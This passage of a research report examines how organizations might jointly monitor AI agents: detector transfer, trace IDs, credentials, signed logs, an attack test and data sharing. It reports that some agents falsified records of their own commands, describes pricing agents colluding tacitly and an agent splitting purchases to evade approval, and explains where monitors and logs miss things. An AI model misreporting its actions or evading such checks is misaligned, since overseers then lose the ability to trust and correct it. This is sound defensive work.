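Reid and colleagues use the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for cases where an organization can fully observe its own agents but not the wider pattern they belong to. Better internal monitoring doesn't close this gap, because the problem comes from how the agents' activities combine.

#### Tasks split among several providers

Companies increasingly use different models for different kinds of work, as Sanna notes, so a single task can pass through several model providers. Suppose one provider's model summarizes a supplier's payment terms, a second provider's model lays out an invoice, and a third provider's model drafts a note about a new bank account. If the account doesn't belong to the supplier, the three steps together amount to fraud, but each provider has seen only one step, which looks like ordinary accounting work.

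Adding up anomaly scores would not help here, because if every step looks normal, each score averages zero and so does the total. The providers would have to link the steps into one trace and examine what each step contained, which means sharing far more than scores. Even then, they might need the supplier to tell them that the account was not its own.

The same problem can arise inside one company. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a person supervising several agents through separate displays. One display lists three tools and another lists four, but none shows the full sequence of eleven. The paper's list of threats comes partly from prompting generative AI, with review by an expert, so the example is better evidence that this could happen than that it does happen.

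#### Correlated pricing

On a marketplace, several sellers may each instruct an agent to maximize profit. Each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price increases, so it stops cutting. Prices settle above the competitive level even though the agents never exchange a message, which economists call tacit collusion. Each seller's records show only an agent responding sensibly to public prices.

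Evidence from ordinary pricing software suggests that the effect can be large. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted algorithmic pricing. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit communication channel. Language-model agents have done the same thing in simulations, but simulations are weaker evidence about real markets.

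A marketplace operator that looks for prices moving together will also find some that do so for legitimate reasons. When steel becomes more expensive, every seller of bearings raises its price. The operator has to subtract this correlated noise, as in the earlier example, before the remaining movement is much evidence of collusion. To do that, it may have to estimate the sellers' costs, which are often private. The agents' reasoning text might reveal the collusion, but the sellers have little reason to volunteer it because, as Reid and colleagues point out, they usually profit from the collusion and their customers pay for it.

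Buyers' agents can also all act at once. Reid and colleagues describe an energy market in which many households' agents notice the same small price cut and switch supplier together. Overwhelmed by demand, the supplier raises its price, and the agents all move to the next supplier. Each switch is the right choice for the household, so a monitor that examines agents one at a time would approve them all. An operator could detect the surge by counting switches across the market, without reading any agent's reasoning.

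#### One vendor's error across many clients

A fault in a widely used product can be too small for any single client to notice. Suppose a vendor runs customer-service agents for 200 businesses, each handling 100 tasks a day, and an update raises the error rate from 2% to 3%. A typical client goes from two errors a day to three, well within its normal variation. Across all the clients, daily errors rise from 400 to 600, an increase of about ten standard deviations, which anyone with the combined figures would notice on the first day.

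The vendor is the obvious party to combine its clients' records, but it may not know which tasks went wrong. It sees what its agents wrote, while the clients learn later that, for example, a refund went to the wrong person. Each client knows about its own errors but not the other clients' errors, and may blame its own settings.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a March 2023 case in which developers found that GPT-4 followed instructions differently and had changed its coding style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Reports on a developer forum revealed the change about 168 hours after it began, and no production monitoring alert fired. The forum was in effect a crude form of joint detection, because each developer had a few odd results that might have been chance, and the shared complaints made chance less likely.

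Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, recommend doing something like this systematically. They interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, and one of their three top priorities is to collect transcripts that users have shared publicly. They note that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way. Public transcripts are a biased sample, though, because people post what surprises them, so a small increase in wrong refunds would probably not produce many posts.

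Clients can also reduce their dependence on one another. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that each client write down rules for the model's behaviour, such as "authentication code must pass security tests", and check them when the model changes. Repeating a fixed set of tests removes the variation caused by customers' changing requests, so a client working alone might detect a shift that its daily error count would hide. It would still miss errors that its tests do not cover.

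A compromised tool can spread through organizations in much the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a popular shared tool that starts returning malicious instructions to every agent that calls it. Each affected organization might notice only an unexpected request or an oddly worded action. Pooling their records can make the attack very clear, because the same text appears in many places. On the agent social network Moltbook, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents, and 60 of the posts were duplicates from a single actor. Once someone identifies such a text, other organizations can search their records for it without a baseline or an anomaly score.

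### Does a baseline learned in one organization work in another?

A company that has just deployed its first agents has no history to compare them with, so it might want to borrow a baseline from a company that has run agents for longer. According to *Rising From the Ashes*, a model trained on one company's human employees rarely transfers directly to another company, because each has its own roles, workflows and ideas of acceptable behaviour.

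Sanna tested whether detectors trained on agents running one language model could spot backdoored agents running another. The study used 1,198 traces from agents running on six models, half of them harmless and half backdoored. Each trace was reduced to 51 measurements, such as the time between steps, the order of tool calls and the size of outputs. Detectors were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on, but only 49.2% of the time on the other five, which is no better than chance.

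The measurements that varied most between models were mainly of timing, so a pause that was unusual for one model could be routine for another. The order and dependencies of the steps were much more stable, but they did not separate harmful from harmless traces well enough on their own. Sanna acknowledges that the timing differences may come partly from the providers' servers and networks. If so, a baseline from one company could fail at another even if both use the same model, because they run it on different machines.

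Pooling the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy. A single detector trained on traces from all six models reached 89.8%, and adding the model's identity as an input raised this to 90.6%. That is a difference of about two of the 240 test traces (40 per model), so a marketplace that cannot identify its visitors' models might lose very little accuracy. But it would need labelled examples from all the models in use, and most of those belong to other organizations.

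Sanna also tried keeping the six detectors separate and taking a majority vote. The vote was correct only 62.8% of the time, because most of the detectors had not been trained on the model being evaluated. Organizations that exchange only verdicts could run into the same problem, even if each detector works well within its own organization.

Other studies found better transfer. Liu and colleagues trained a detector without any traces from one model, and it still outperformed untrained detectors on that model's traces. They had first converted every trace to a common format, with the same names for equivalent actions, which reduced superficial differences between traces. All the traces also came from the same agent software and the same set of test tasks, so this was an easier test than using a detector at a different company.

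*TrajAD* (2026) varied the type of work instead. Its detector was trained on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested on agents controlling a body in a physical or simulated environment. It did better there than a model with no special training, but its ability to locate the step where things went wrong transferred less well. A company using a borrowed detector might therefore learn that something was wrong with a session but still have to search the whole trace for the faulty step.

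Rimal reports the most optimistic result, after converting employees' activity logs and agents' traces into the same measurements. A detector trained on 329,000 days of employee activity kept 97% of its detection power when applied to agents. This result and *Rising From the Ashes* could both hold, despite their apparent conflict, if the detector was already weak on employees. General signs of unusual activity may also carry over more easily than one company's expectations of a purchasing clerk.

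These studies tested transfer between models, types of task, or people and agents, which is only a rough guide to transfer between companies. The wider literature adds little, because six of the eleven detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had no test on a different benchmark and the other five had only a partial one. Some detectors would also be awkward to share. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that *TraceAegis* needs labelled templates for each scenario, so every new company would have to supply its own. MindGuard needs access to the model's internal attention weights, which a deployer using a closed model cannot see.

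Rimal found that a detector's blind spots transfer along with its detection power, so it may miss the same kinds of attack among agents that it missed among employees. Some apparent blind spots, however, are mistakes in the testing. Rimal's detectors scored about 0.52 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at recognizing tool misuse in synthetic data, but between 0.81 and 0.94 on 500 traces from an existing benchmark. The synthetic examples had created the weakness. That is also a reason to be cautious about Sanna's results, because those backdoors were synthetic too.

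Shared blind spots matter most when every organization in a group uses the same detector. Suppose nine organizations can all observe a type of attack, and each uses a different detector that misses it half the time. If the misses are independent, all nine detectors will miss the same attack about once in 512 attacks. If the organizations all use the same detector and see similar data, they could all miss the same half of the attacks.

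## How can records held by different organizations be joined?

To combine weak signals or reconstruct a task, organizations have to know which of their records concern the same task and the same agent. Matching credentials and a matching hostname connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations, but routine monitoring can't depend on that kind of luck.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent, P-7, searches the marketplace for bearings, asks a seller's agent for a price, places an order and then cancels it. In simplified form, the three logs might look like this:

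| Step | Manufacturer | Marketplace | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 10:00:00, agent P-7, task 4bf9, `search_catalog` | 10:00:01, key K-12, request 88a1, `item_query` | No record |
| Price request | 10:00:40, agent P-7, task 4bf9, `send_message` | No record | 09:59:11, conversation 301, `quote_requested` |
| Order | 10:01:30, agent P-7, task 4bf9, `place_order` | 10:01:31, key K-12, order 7731, `order_created` | 10:00:01, order 7731, `new_sale` |
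| Cancellation | 10:05:00, agent P-7, task 4bf9, `cancel_order` | 10:05:01, key K-12, order 7731, `status_void` | 10:03:31, order 7731, `buyer_withdrew` |

The two companies' records of the search have no task label in common. The manufacturer labels every step with task 4bf9, but its software doesn't send that label to the marketplace, which assigns its own request number. The marketplace also records the API key, but three of the manufacturer's agents share key K-12, so the key identifies the company but not the specific agent, P-7.

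The marketplace has no record of the price request because it saves only one message in ten to limit storage costs. The seller recorded the request, but its clock is 90 seconds slow. According to the logged times, the seller received the request 49 seconds before the agent began to search.

The order number partly solves this problem. It appears in both the marketplace's and the seller's logs, and the manufacturer can use it too if the manufacturer saves the marketplace's reply. The two logs' timestamps for the same order differ by 90 seconds, which reveals the clock error. Adding 90 seconds to the seller's timestamp for the price request gives 10:00:41, one second after P-7 sent its message. On a quiet marketplace, that would probably be enough to match the request to the message, but if the marketplace relays 50 messages a second, a two-second window contains 100 candidates. Order numbers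 also don't exist until somebody places an order, so they can't link searches, negotiations or abandoned attempts.

The cancellation has a different name in each log, so a program that counted `cancel_order` events would find one in the manufacturer's log and none in the other two.

### Passing an identifier along

The usual remedy for lost identifiers is to send one with every request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a common format for this, a line of metadata called `traceparent`:

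`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two characters give the version. The next 32 are the trace ID, which stays the same throughout the task. The following 16 identify the caller's current operation, and the last two show whether the caller may have recorded it. In the purchase, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer's software generates a random trace ID and attaches it to P-7's price request, along with an ID for its own operation.
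2. The marketplace records both IDs and creates one for its own operation. It passes the request to the seller with the same trace ID and the marketplace's operation ID.
3. The seller records what it receives and does the same for any service that it calls in turn.
4. An investigator collects every record with that trace ID and follows the operation IDs from each record back to its caller.

This also solves most of the problem of unsynchronized clocks. Each record points to the operation that caused it, so the investigator can order the steps even if the timestamps disagree.

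Organizations that keep only a sample of their records also need to choose the same sample. If each of the three organizations independently keeps a random 1%, the chance that all three keep a given exchange is one in a million. They can all keep the same 1% by basing the choice on the trace ID, for example by keeping every trace whose ID ends in a number below a set value. Sundaram's 2022 request for a review of the standard's second version describes a flag that supports this by marking part of the ID as random. But the organizations would still discard the records of 99% of harmful tasks. W3C mentions another technique, in which a service waits for the result of a request before deciding whether to keep its record. To use this across organizations, each would have to hold full records for perhaps a day, and any that noticed something odd would have to send the others the trace ID before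 they deleted theirs.

A receiving organization may also restart a trace with a new ID, which breaks the link to the sender's records. The standard allows this to protect privacy but calls for as few restarts as possible. A marketplace that restarts traces could store each old ID with its new one, so that it can reconnect the traces during an investigation.

A trace ID doesn't prove who sent it. The W3C warns that an attacker could forge IDs that collide with real ones and make the monitoring data unusable. If a group of sellers added up anomaly scores by trace ID alone, they might blame one customer for another's activity.

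### Agreeing on names

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that develops common formats for telemetry. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to operations, such as `invoke_agent` for calling an agent and `execute_tool` for using a tool. It also defines fields for the agent's ID, the conversation, the model and the ID of each model response. A deployer that saves the response ID could ask the model provider to find the same response in the provider's logs.

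The field names have been changing, which makes them less useful for matching records. OpenTelemetry marked the agent conventions as still in development, and version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to a release history from the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry advises that existing software keep using the older names by default, so two organizations can both follow the conventions and still produce logs that don't match. Arthur, a vendor of AI monitoring tools, compares two competing sets of names that both work within OpenTelemetry.

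A settled standard could get everyone to record a tool call as `execute_tool`, but for the same cancellation the manufacturer would still call the tool `cancel_order` and the seller would still call the result `buyer_withdrew`. Somebody has to write a translation table for each trade and update it whenever a participant changes its software.

### What MCP and A2A carry

Two protocols handle much of the traffic between agents and other organizations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents give tasks to one another.

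| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | Optional field in each request | Recommended, in the web request's headers |
| Task ID | Only if the application defines one | Yes |
| Caller's identity | Self-reported software name, plus an access token if the server requires one | Left to the web connection that carries the message |
| The other side's internal steps | No | Only through an optional extension |

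Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, reserves fields for the W3C identifiers but makes them optional. Model Context Protocol's proposal for those fields explains that developers might otherwise choose different field names and break the traces. The specification also tells servers not to treat requests on one connection as a single session, so without a trace ID, a marketplace can't assume that two requests on the same connection belong to the same task. The client can state its name and version, but the protocol does not verify them, and the specification advises against using them for security decisions.

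A2A's guidance for businesses recommends passing trace IDs in the web headers. An early version of the A2A specification keeps identity out of the messages, so a company that saves only the messages may lose the evidence of who sent them. The protocol gives each task its own ID, which both sides can log. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, an A2A exchange also includes a card describing the agent, the messages and the task's output. The caller does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

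Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that returns a list of the tools and agents the other side used. If one of those agents also supports the extension, its list can be included in the first. This would give an investigator almost the whole trace, but few sellers would want a customer to see how their agent arrived at a price. A narrower extension from the company Aion sends only the trace ID and relies on both sides looking up the rest in a shared logging system, which a manufacturer and its sellers probably don't have.

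### Proving who the agent is and who authorized it

A trace ID can link P-7's steps within one purchase, but the sellers in the earlier example need to recognize the same agent across a whole quarter and know who authorized it.

Access tokens provide some of this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an authorization server in MCP issues a token that records who the client is and what the user has granted. The server that receives the token checks that it is valid, intended for that server and broad enough for the request. The marketplace can therefore learn that the manufacturer's account allowed the order without learning which agent placed it. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* argues that the MCP specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation or audit. Tigera has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells security software, but the specification's warning about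 unverified client names supports the point about identity.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes filling this gap by extending OAuth and a related sign-in standard, according to a summary in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026). A user gives the agent limited authority and can later revoke it, and the credential preserves a chain of accountability.

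For the purchase, the manufacturer might sign a credential allowing P-7 to buy bearings on this marketplace, for up to $1,000 per order, until Friday. The credential would also contain P-7's public key. P-7's software would sign each request with the matching private key, and the marketplace would check both signatures before logging the credential's number. If P-7 delegated the delivery to a shipping agent, it would issue that agent a narrower credential that referred to P-7's credential. An investigator could then follow the references from the shipping agent back to the manufacturer.

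Records can be joined only if both organizations keep them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that when an agent delegates work to another company's agent, the two companies' audit systems must produce consistent records of the delegation and its scope. They find that no single standard for this has been widely adopted.

A credential can also be out of date. If the manufacturer lowers P-7's limit on Wednesday, the marketplace will keep accepting the old limit until Friday unless the manufacturer revokes the credential and the marketplace checks for revocations. Shorter expiry times reduce this problem but require more frequent contact with the issuer.

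A2A's agent cards can now carry signatures too. Lin (2026) stresses in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that a card is not an authorization decision. The signature shows only who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, so a fraudulent seller's card can have a valid signature.

### Signed and shared logs

Organizations that exchange records also need to know that nobody has changed them. The seller could sign the part of its log that covers order 7731 and send it to the marketplace. If the seller later gave a different account of the order, the marketplace could produce the signed version.

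The signature shows that someone with the seller's key committed to that record, but not that the record is true. A signed record that says "shipped 500 bearings" will pass every check even if the seller shipped none. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own commands, and signing those transcripts would only have preserved the false entries. The seller could also leave an embarrassing message out of the segment before signing it.

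A hash chain makes it harder to change or remove records later. The log's owner combines the hash of each new entry with the previous link and hashes the result:

new link = hash(previous link + hash(new entry))

Changing an old entry changes every link after it. The marketplace can also let an auditor check the chain without showing other customers' entries, because the auditor needs only the hashes of those entries. The marketplace should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess a short entry, such as an order total, and test the guess against the hash.

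The chain doesn't show whether its owner has deleted the last few entries. The owner could also rebuild the whole chain with different entries and sign the new version. The participants can guard against both by sending one another their latest links, say once an hour. If the seller's log no longer leads to the link the seller sent at noon, the others know the log has been altered.

Organizations could also write to a single shared log that everyone can check. *Certificate transparency* works this way for websites, with public logs of the certificates that identify them. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a prototype with a similar log of agents' registrations and later changes in status. That log would help a marketplace find out who registered P-7, but it wouldn't show what P-7 did.

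No log can show an event that nobody recorded. Signed receipts can help when only one side is dishonest. If the marketplace signs a receipt for every order and cancellation, and the manufacturer keeps them, the manufacturer can use a receipt to prove that the marketplace later dropped an order from its log. Two organizations that agree to hide an event can still both leave it out of their logs.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure test

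Nguyen and Husain's November 2026 paper combines many of these measures. Each organization in ATI runs its own certificate authority, which issues certificates to its agents. Partners exchange the authorities' public keys and need no common authority above them. An agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, so an agent cannot simply choose another agent's identifier.

When a request arrives, the system checks the signature and certificate. It also checks that the agent about to run has its approved model, tools and system prompt (standing instructions). It applies rules to every database read or write, such as letting one organization's agent read another's records but not change them. A signed hash chain records each allowed action, with the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs.

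Nguyen and Husain tested 14 attacks, most of them 75 times, using five models and five wordings. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped, although four of the five were also among the models under test. Some of the results were:

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
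| Someone secretly replaces an agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| One organization tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| Data that an agent reads contains a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The paper reports a rise from 43% to 84% across all the attacks, but that average includes some values inferred by reasoning rather than measured. For the 11 attacks tested in every configuration, the rise was from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them (92% against 91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. Results for attacks that no check targeted varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between configurations, so differences of that size may be noise.

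These figures measure how well the system blocks attacks and provide little evidence about joining records. All eight organizations ran inside a single program and wrote to one shared log, so nobody had to match separate logs with different clocks, formats or sampling rules. The attack tests used only two of the organizations. The system checked the sender's certificate only where the request first entered the federation, and the log did not record which agent had delegated work to which. A real deployment would need a certificate check at every boundary and a separate log for each organization.

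In a short test, the log exposed every altered entry but, as expected, missed deletions from the end. It also flagged requests that combined private data from two offices, which the other checks could not block without blocking honest work. The log can't distinguish these requests from honest work either, so a person would have to review each flag.

The model check also depends on the security of the machine running the calling agent. In the software package that the researchers released with the experiment, that machine reports which model and prompt the agent is using, and a compromised machine could report false information. Otsuka and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that can prove which code they are running. Nguyen and Husain suggest such hardware as an improvement but have not added it.

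### Does identifying the agent track the person?

An identifier that lets sellers recognize a faulty agent also lets them build a history of the agent's user. The manufacturer's history would reveal its suppliers and production plans. A person's history could reveal far more if their agent contacts a pharmacy, a lender and a divorce lawyer. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI's certificates and logs may expose communication patterns and relationships between organizations, and that the system lacks comprehensive privacy controls.

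Even the trace ID, which usually lasts for only one task, has drawn this objection. W3C acknowledges that a service could link requests within a transaction and guess who made them, but calls the concern "theoretical rather than practical". In a 2020 privacy review, Doty criticized the draft standard for sometimes minimizing the risks and leaving the safeguards unspecified or discouraged. His criticism applies more strongly to an agent's identifier, which may last for years.

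The objection is a good reason to avoid one permanent, universal identifier. But refusing all identifiers would add little privacy while many agents work through their users' own accounts, which are already persistent and often contain a name. A separate credential for the agent could reveal less, particularly if it names only the responsible organization and the permissions the task requires.

A narrower design gives the agent a different identifier for each counterparty. The manufacturer could hash a secret together with each seller's name and use the result as P-7's identifier with that seller. P-7's identifier would stay the same across its dealings with any one seller, so that seller could still build a baseline for P-7. Two sellers that compared their lists of identifiers would find no match for P-7. OpenID Connect, a common standard for signing in to websites, already offers this for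 human users.

This privacy makes joint detection harder. If the nine sellers in the earlier example couldn't match their identifiers for the faulty agent, they couldn't add up their scores and would have to rely on separate alarms, which rarely caught it.

The nine sellers could instead share an identifier that is valid only within their group and changes every quarter. They could still add up a quarter's cancellations, but they couldn't extend the history into the next quarter or link it to the agent's dealings with anyone else. Alternatively, an independent issuer could create a separate identifier for each seller and keep the key that links them. The issuer would reveal a link only under agreed conditions, such as when two sellers had flagged the same agent. The sellers wouldn't have to rely on a deployer that might refuse to help, but the issuer's records would become a valuable target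 for attackers.

None of these designs hides much if the sellers can match other details in their records. All nine sellers ship to the same factory, so they could recognize the manufacturer by its delivery address. Separate identifiers would better protect an agent that only looks up information, because it leaves fewer other details to match.

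## Which data can be shared, and what does each kind reveal?

A shared identifier lets two organizations find their records of the same task, but they must still decide how much of those records to exchange. More detail usually helps detection but exposes more about customers and the business. The table ranks six kinds of data from least to most revealing, with examples from the bearings purchase. The staleness column gives rough estimates.

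| Kind of data | Example | What it can detect | When it goes stale | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indicators** | A fraudulent seller's bank account | The same account, file or address in use again | Within hours for some addresses, after years for some tools | Usually little |
| **Alerts** | "Key K-12 cancelled too many orders" | An agent that misbehaves at several companies | Within days, or once someone has checked it | A suspected customer, and what the detector looks for |
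| **Aggregate statistics** | Weekly cancellations across all customers | Small faults spread over many users | After weeks or months | Sales volumes, and individuals if the groups are small |
| **Trace metadata** | P-7 messaged 12 sellers in 40 seconds | Odd sequences and tasks split among organizations | When the model or software changes | Who deals with whom, and when |
| **Tool calls** | `place_order`, 500 bearings, $900, delivery address | Actions beyond the agent's authority | When the tools or limits change | Prices, personal details, sometimes passwords |
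| **Full transcripts with reasoning text** | P-7's instructions, messages and reasoning | Motives, and mistakes that look normal from outside | Slowly as evidence, but with each new model as training data | Nearly everything above, plus business strategy and gaps in security |

The ranking has exceptions. If a marketplace publishes the average price that two customers paid, each can work out what the other paid, which is more than most alerts would reveal.

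Organizations can also share data in stages. In July, a hostname and a few credentials were enough to connect OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's, without either company handing over its full logs. A monitoring group could routinely exchange indicators like these and request tool calls or transcripts only after a match, though this would miss activity that leaves no indicator to match.

### Indicators of known attacks

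Security teams have exchanged indicators for decades. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks them by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes rank lowest because, although a hash identifies one file almost perfectly, any change to the file produces a new hash. Network addresses and domain names take somewhat more effort to replace. The attacker's tools and methods rank highest. They last longest but take the most work to identify and are more likely to match harmless activity. In January 2023, one open collection held about 5.5 million file hashes and 65 million domain names, but only 631 descriptions of groups and their methods.

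Indicators are easy to share and reveal little about whoever found them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its industry partners circulated nine file hashes and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names to help organizations search for APT33, a state-sponsored group. The centre also runs a filter that stops public bodies' computers from looking up known malicious domains. In 2021 it blocked more than 160 million of 602 billion lookups. Once someone identifies a malicious domain, the filter protects more than 925 organizations from it.

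However, indicators catch only known attacks, and an agent's next attack may not reuse the same items. Hugging Face reported that its intruders ran their control servers on public services and kept moving them, so a list of addresses could have been out of date within days. Paine and colleagues add that cloud services and private networks are putting more systems behind each address, which makes addresses less specific as indicators.

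Some harmful behaviour has no indicator. The faulty purchasing agent that cancels too many orders uses its own account, the manufacturer's real network address and the marketplace's ordinary tools. An indicator based on any of these would also flag the agent's legitimate orders. Indicators are much better for detecting repeated activity, such as the same malicious instructions appearing in several companies' records.

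Standards for exchanging indicators already exist. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for recording an indicator and its context, such as the attack it belongs to. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for sending those records between organizations' systems. Together they let a company load a partner's indicators into its own security tools without retyping them.

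The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) adds a label for who may see the information:

- **TLP:CLEAR:** anyone.
- **TLP:GREEN:** the recipient's wider community.
- **TLP:AMBER:** the recipient's organization and its clients.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT:** the recipient's organization only.
- **TLP:RED:** only the people in the original exchange.

Paine and colleagues swap the meanings of TLP:AMBER and TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a mistake that could lead a recipient to share a confidential warning with its clients. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI privately about the hostname, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which limits sharing to the recipient's organization, would have suited the message because OpenAI's staff could have searched their own systems without telling anyone outside.

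TLP relies on trust, and its labels don't limit how long recipients keep the information or what they use it for. That matters little for a file hash, but organizations sharing a customer's transcript would need a separate agreement on retention and use.

### What should a description of agent behaviour contain?

If only behaviour distinguishes a harmful agent, organizations need a way to describe behaviour to one another. In a commentary for SC Media, the co-founders of the AI insurance company AIUC call for a common format covering what the agent was doing, what went wrong, which safeguards failed and what the consequences were. They also want companies to save the outside webpages and files that an agent read, because a page containing malicious instructions may change or disappear before anyone investigates.

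These details would explain an incident, but another company's detector also needs to know what to search for and how often it will be wrong. A made-up description of the agent that split a large purchase to avoid human approval might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | At least ten orders in one hour, with different sellers, each slightly below the buyer's approval limit |
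| Records needed | Order amounts, times and a customer identifier |
| Agent | Model, version and tools, if known |
| Failed safeguard | The approval rule checked each order separately |
| Consequence | $10,800 spent without approval |
| Harmless matches | 3 in 200,000 ordinary sessions, mostly annual restocking |
| Dates | Seen twice, most recently in March; check again after the next model update |
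| Handling | TLP:AMBER |

Recipients need the number of harmless matches, which is easy to leave out, to tell whether the description is usable. At a rate of 3 harmless matches per 200,000 sessions, a group handling 10 million sessions a day would get about 150 false alerts a day, which a small team could review.

The description uses "the buyer's approval limit" instead of $1,000, which hides the manufacturer's limit and makes the rule useful to companies with different limits. But removing context often makes an indicator less useful, and Paine and colleagues warn that the loss can be large when defenders generalize one for privacy. In their experience, people also censor themselves more in large groups and in groups whose members don't trust one another. The description still reveals that a weak approval rule exists, so the manufacturer should fix that rule before sharing the description.

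### Hashing does little to hide guessable values

Organizations could try to protect sensitive values by exchanging hashes of them. If two companies hash the same network address, they get the same result and learn that they have a match without sending the address itself. The trouble is that anyone who receives the hash can hash every possible address and look for the one that matches. The older and still common type of internet address, IPv4, has 32 bits:

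2³² ÷ 1 billion hashes per second ≈ 4.3 seconds

A good graphics card can exceed that speed. The same calculation for other values shows when hashing works:

| Hashed value | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Order total up to $1 million, in cents | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| IPv4 address | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| Ten-digit phone number | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

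A deliberately slow hash would help a little. If each guess took a tenth of a second, one machine would need almost 14 years to try every IPv4 address, but a thousand machines would need only five days. The delay would also slow honest users, since hashing one address for each of 10 million daily sessions would occupy a single machine for more than 11 days.

Members could mix a secret value into every hash so that outsiders can't test guesses. But all members need the same secret for their hashes to match, so any member could still recover the others' addresses by guessing. Cryptographic matching, which the next section covers, can limit this guessing.

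Hashing is much safer for long random strings. If OpenAI had found the access tokens its agents collected in July but not known which company issued them, it could have sent hashes of the tokens to several companies. The issuer could have recognized its own tokens, while the others would have learned nothing that let them log in.

### Counts and traces can reveal a lot

Aggregate statistics can expose individual members of a group through subtraction. If nine sellers publish only their combined number of cancellations, eight of them can pool their own counts and calculate the ninth's. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives a similar example. If a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must be "high", even if the publisher has hidden that category for being too small. A reader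 who knows whose conversation it is learns something about that person.

Trace metadata can reveal a company's plans even without message text. Suppose a manufacturer's agent, which normally contacts bearing sellers, spends a week contacting factory landlords in another country and a firm that specializes in redundancies. A competitor could guess that the manufacturer plans to move production. The same metadata is useful for detection because it includes timings, tool names and message sizes. Sanna's detectors relied only on measurements of this kind.

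Tool calls add the details of each action (its arguments), which allow far more specific checks. A monitor can detect that a payment went to an account the supplier doesn't own, or that an agent contacted a real company instead of a fictional test target. Removing every argument would prevent these checks, but a deployer could replace some arguments with categories, such as "payment of $500 to $1,000 to a new account". A monitor could still detect an unusual payment from these categories, but not which supplier the agent was supposed to pay.

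Transcripts are the only records here that may explain why an agent acted. They also contain the deployer's instructions, which may have taken months to write, and the model's reasoning text, which a competing provider could use to train its own model. A purchasing agent's reasoning might include the highest price its owner would pay, which would be useful to a seller.

### Removing names does not make a transcript anonymous

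An organization might delete names, email addresses and account numbers before sharing a transcript. The remaining details can still identify its subject when someone combines them. Suppose a transcript comes from one of 300,000 manufacturers. One in 50 uses the type of bearing it mentions, one in 100 is in the right region and one in 30 had a production line stop that week. If these details are independent, the number of manufacturers that fit all three is:

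300,000 ÷ (50 × 100 × 30) = 2

Real details overlap, so more candidates might remain, but a long transcript contains dozens of details.

Finding these combinations used to take a skilled person a lot of time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles or conversations. The agent identified, with high precision, users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a set of interviews with professionals about working with AI. The researchers estimate the same work would take a dedicated human investigator hours. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) also reports on re-identifying people in the interview dataset.

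Lermen and colleagues also tested matching people between two databases of pseudonymous text, which is closer to a monitoring group's situation. A seller that received the manufacturer's transcript could compare it with its own orders. If only one customer had bought 500 bearings at 10:01 that morning, the seller could identify the manufacturer without searching the internet.

Asking a model to remove personal details is unreliable too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had a small Claude model summarize 100 synthetic medical conversations and told it to leave out identifying information. The person's gender still appeared in 53% of the summaries, their disease in 49% and their age in 22%. None of these details identifies someone on its own, but someone who already knows a little about the person can combine them to narrow down who it is.

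Even with the names removed, a transcript needs restrictions on who can read it and how long they can keep it, because other details can make re-identification possible. Sharing only the steps around an alert would remove many of those details.

### Nobody can share records they did not keep

How long each organization keeps its records limits what any group can detect later. If Services Australia had deleted its access logs after 30 days, the logs of the June 18 access to its Medicare portal would have been gone for almost eight weeks by the time OpenAI told the agency about it. When defenders get a new indicator, they can search for past attacks only in logs that still exist.

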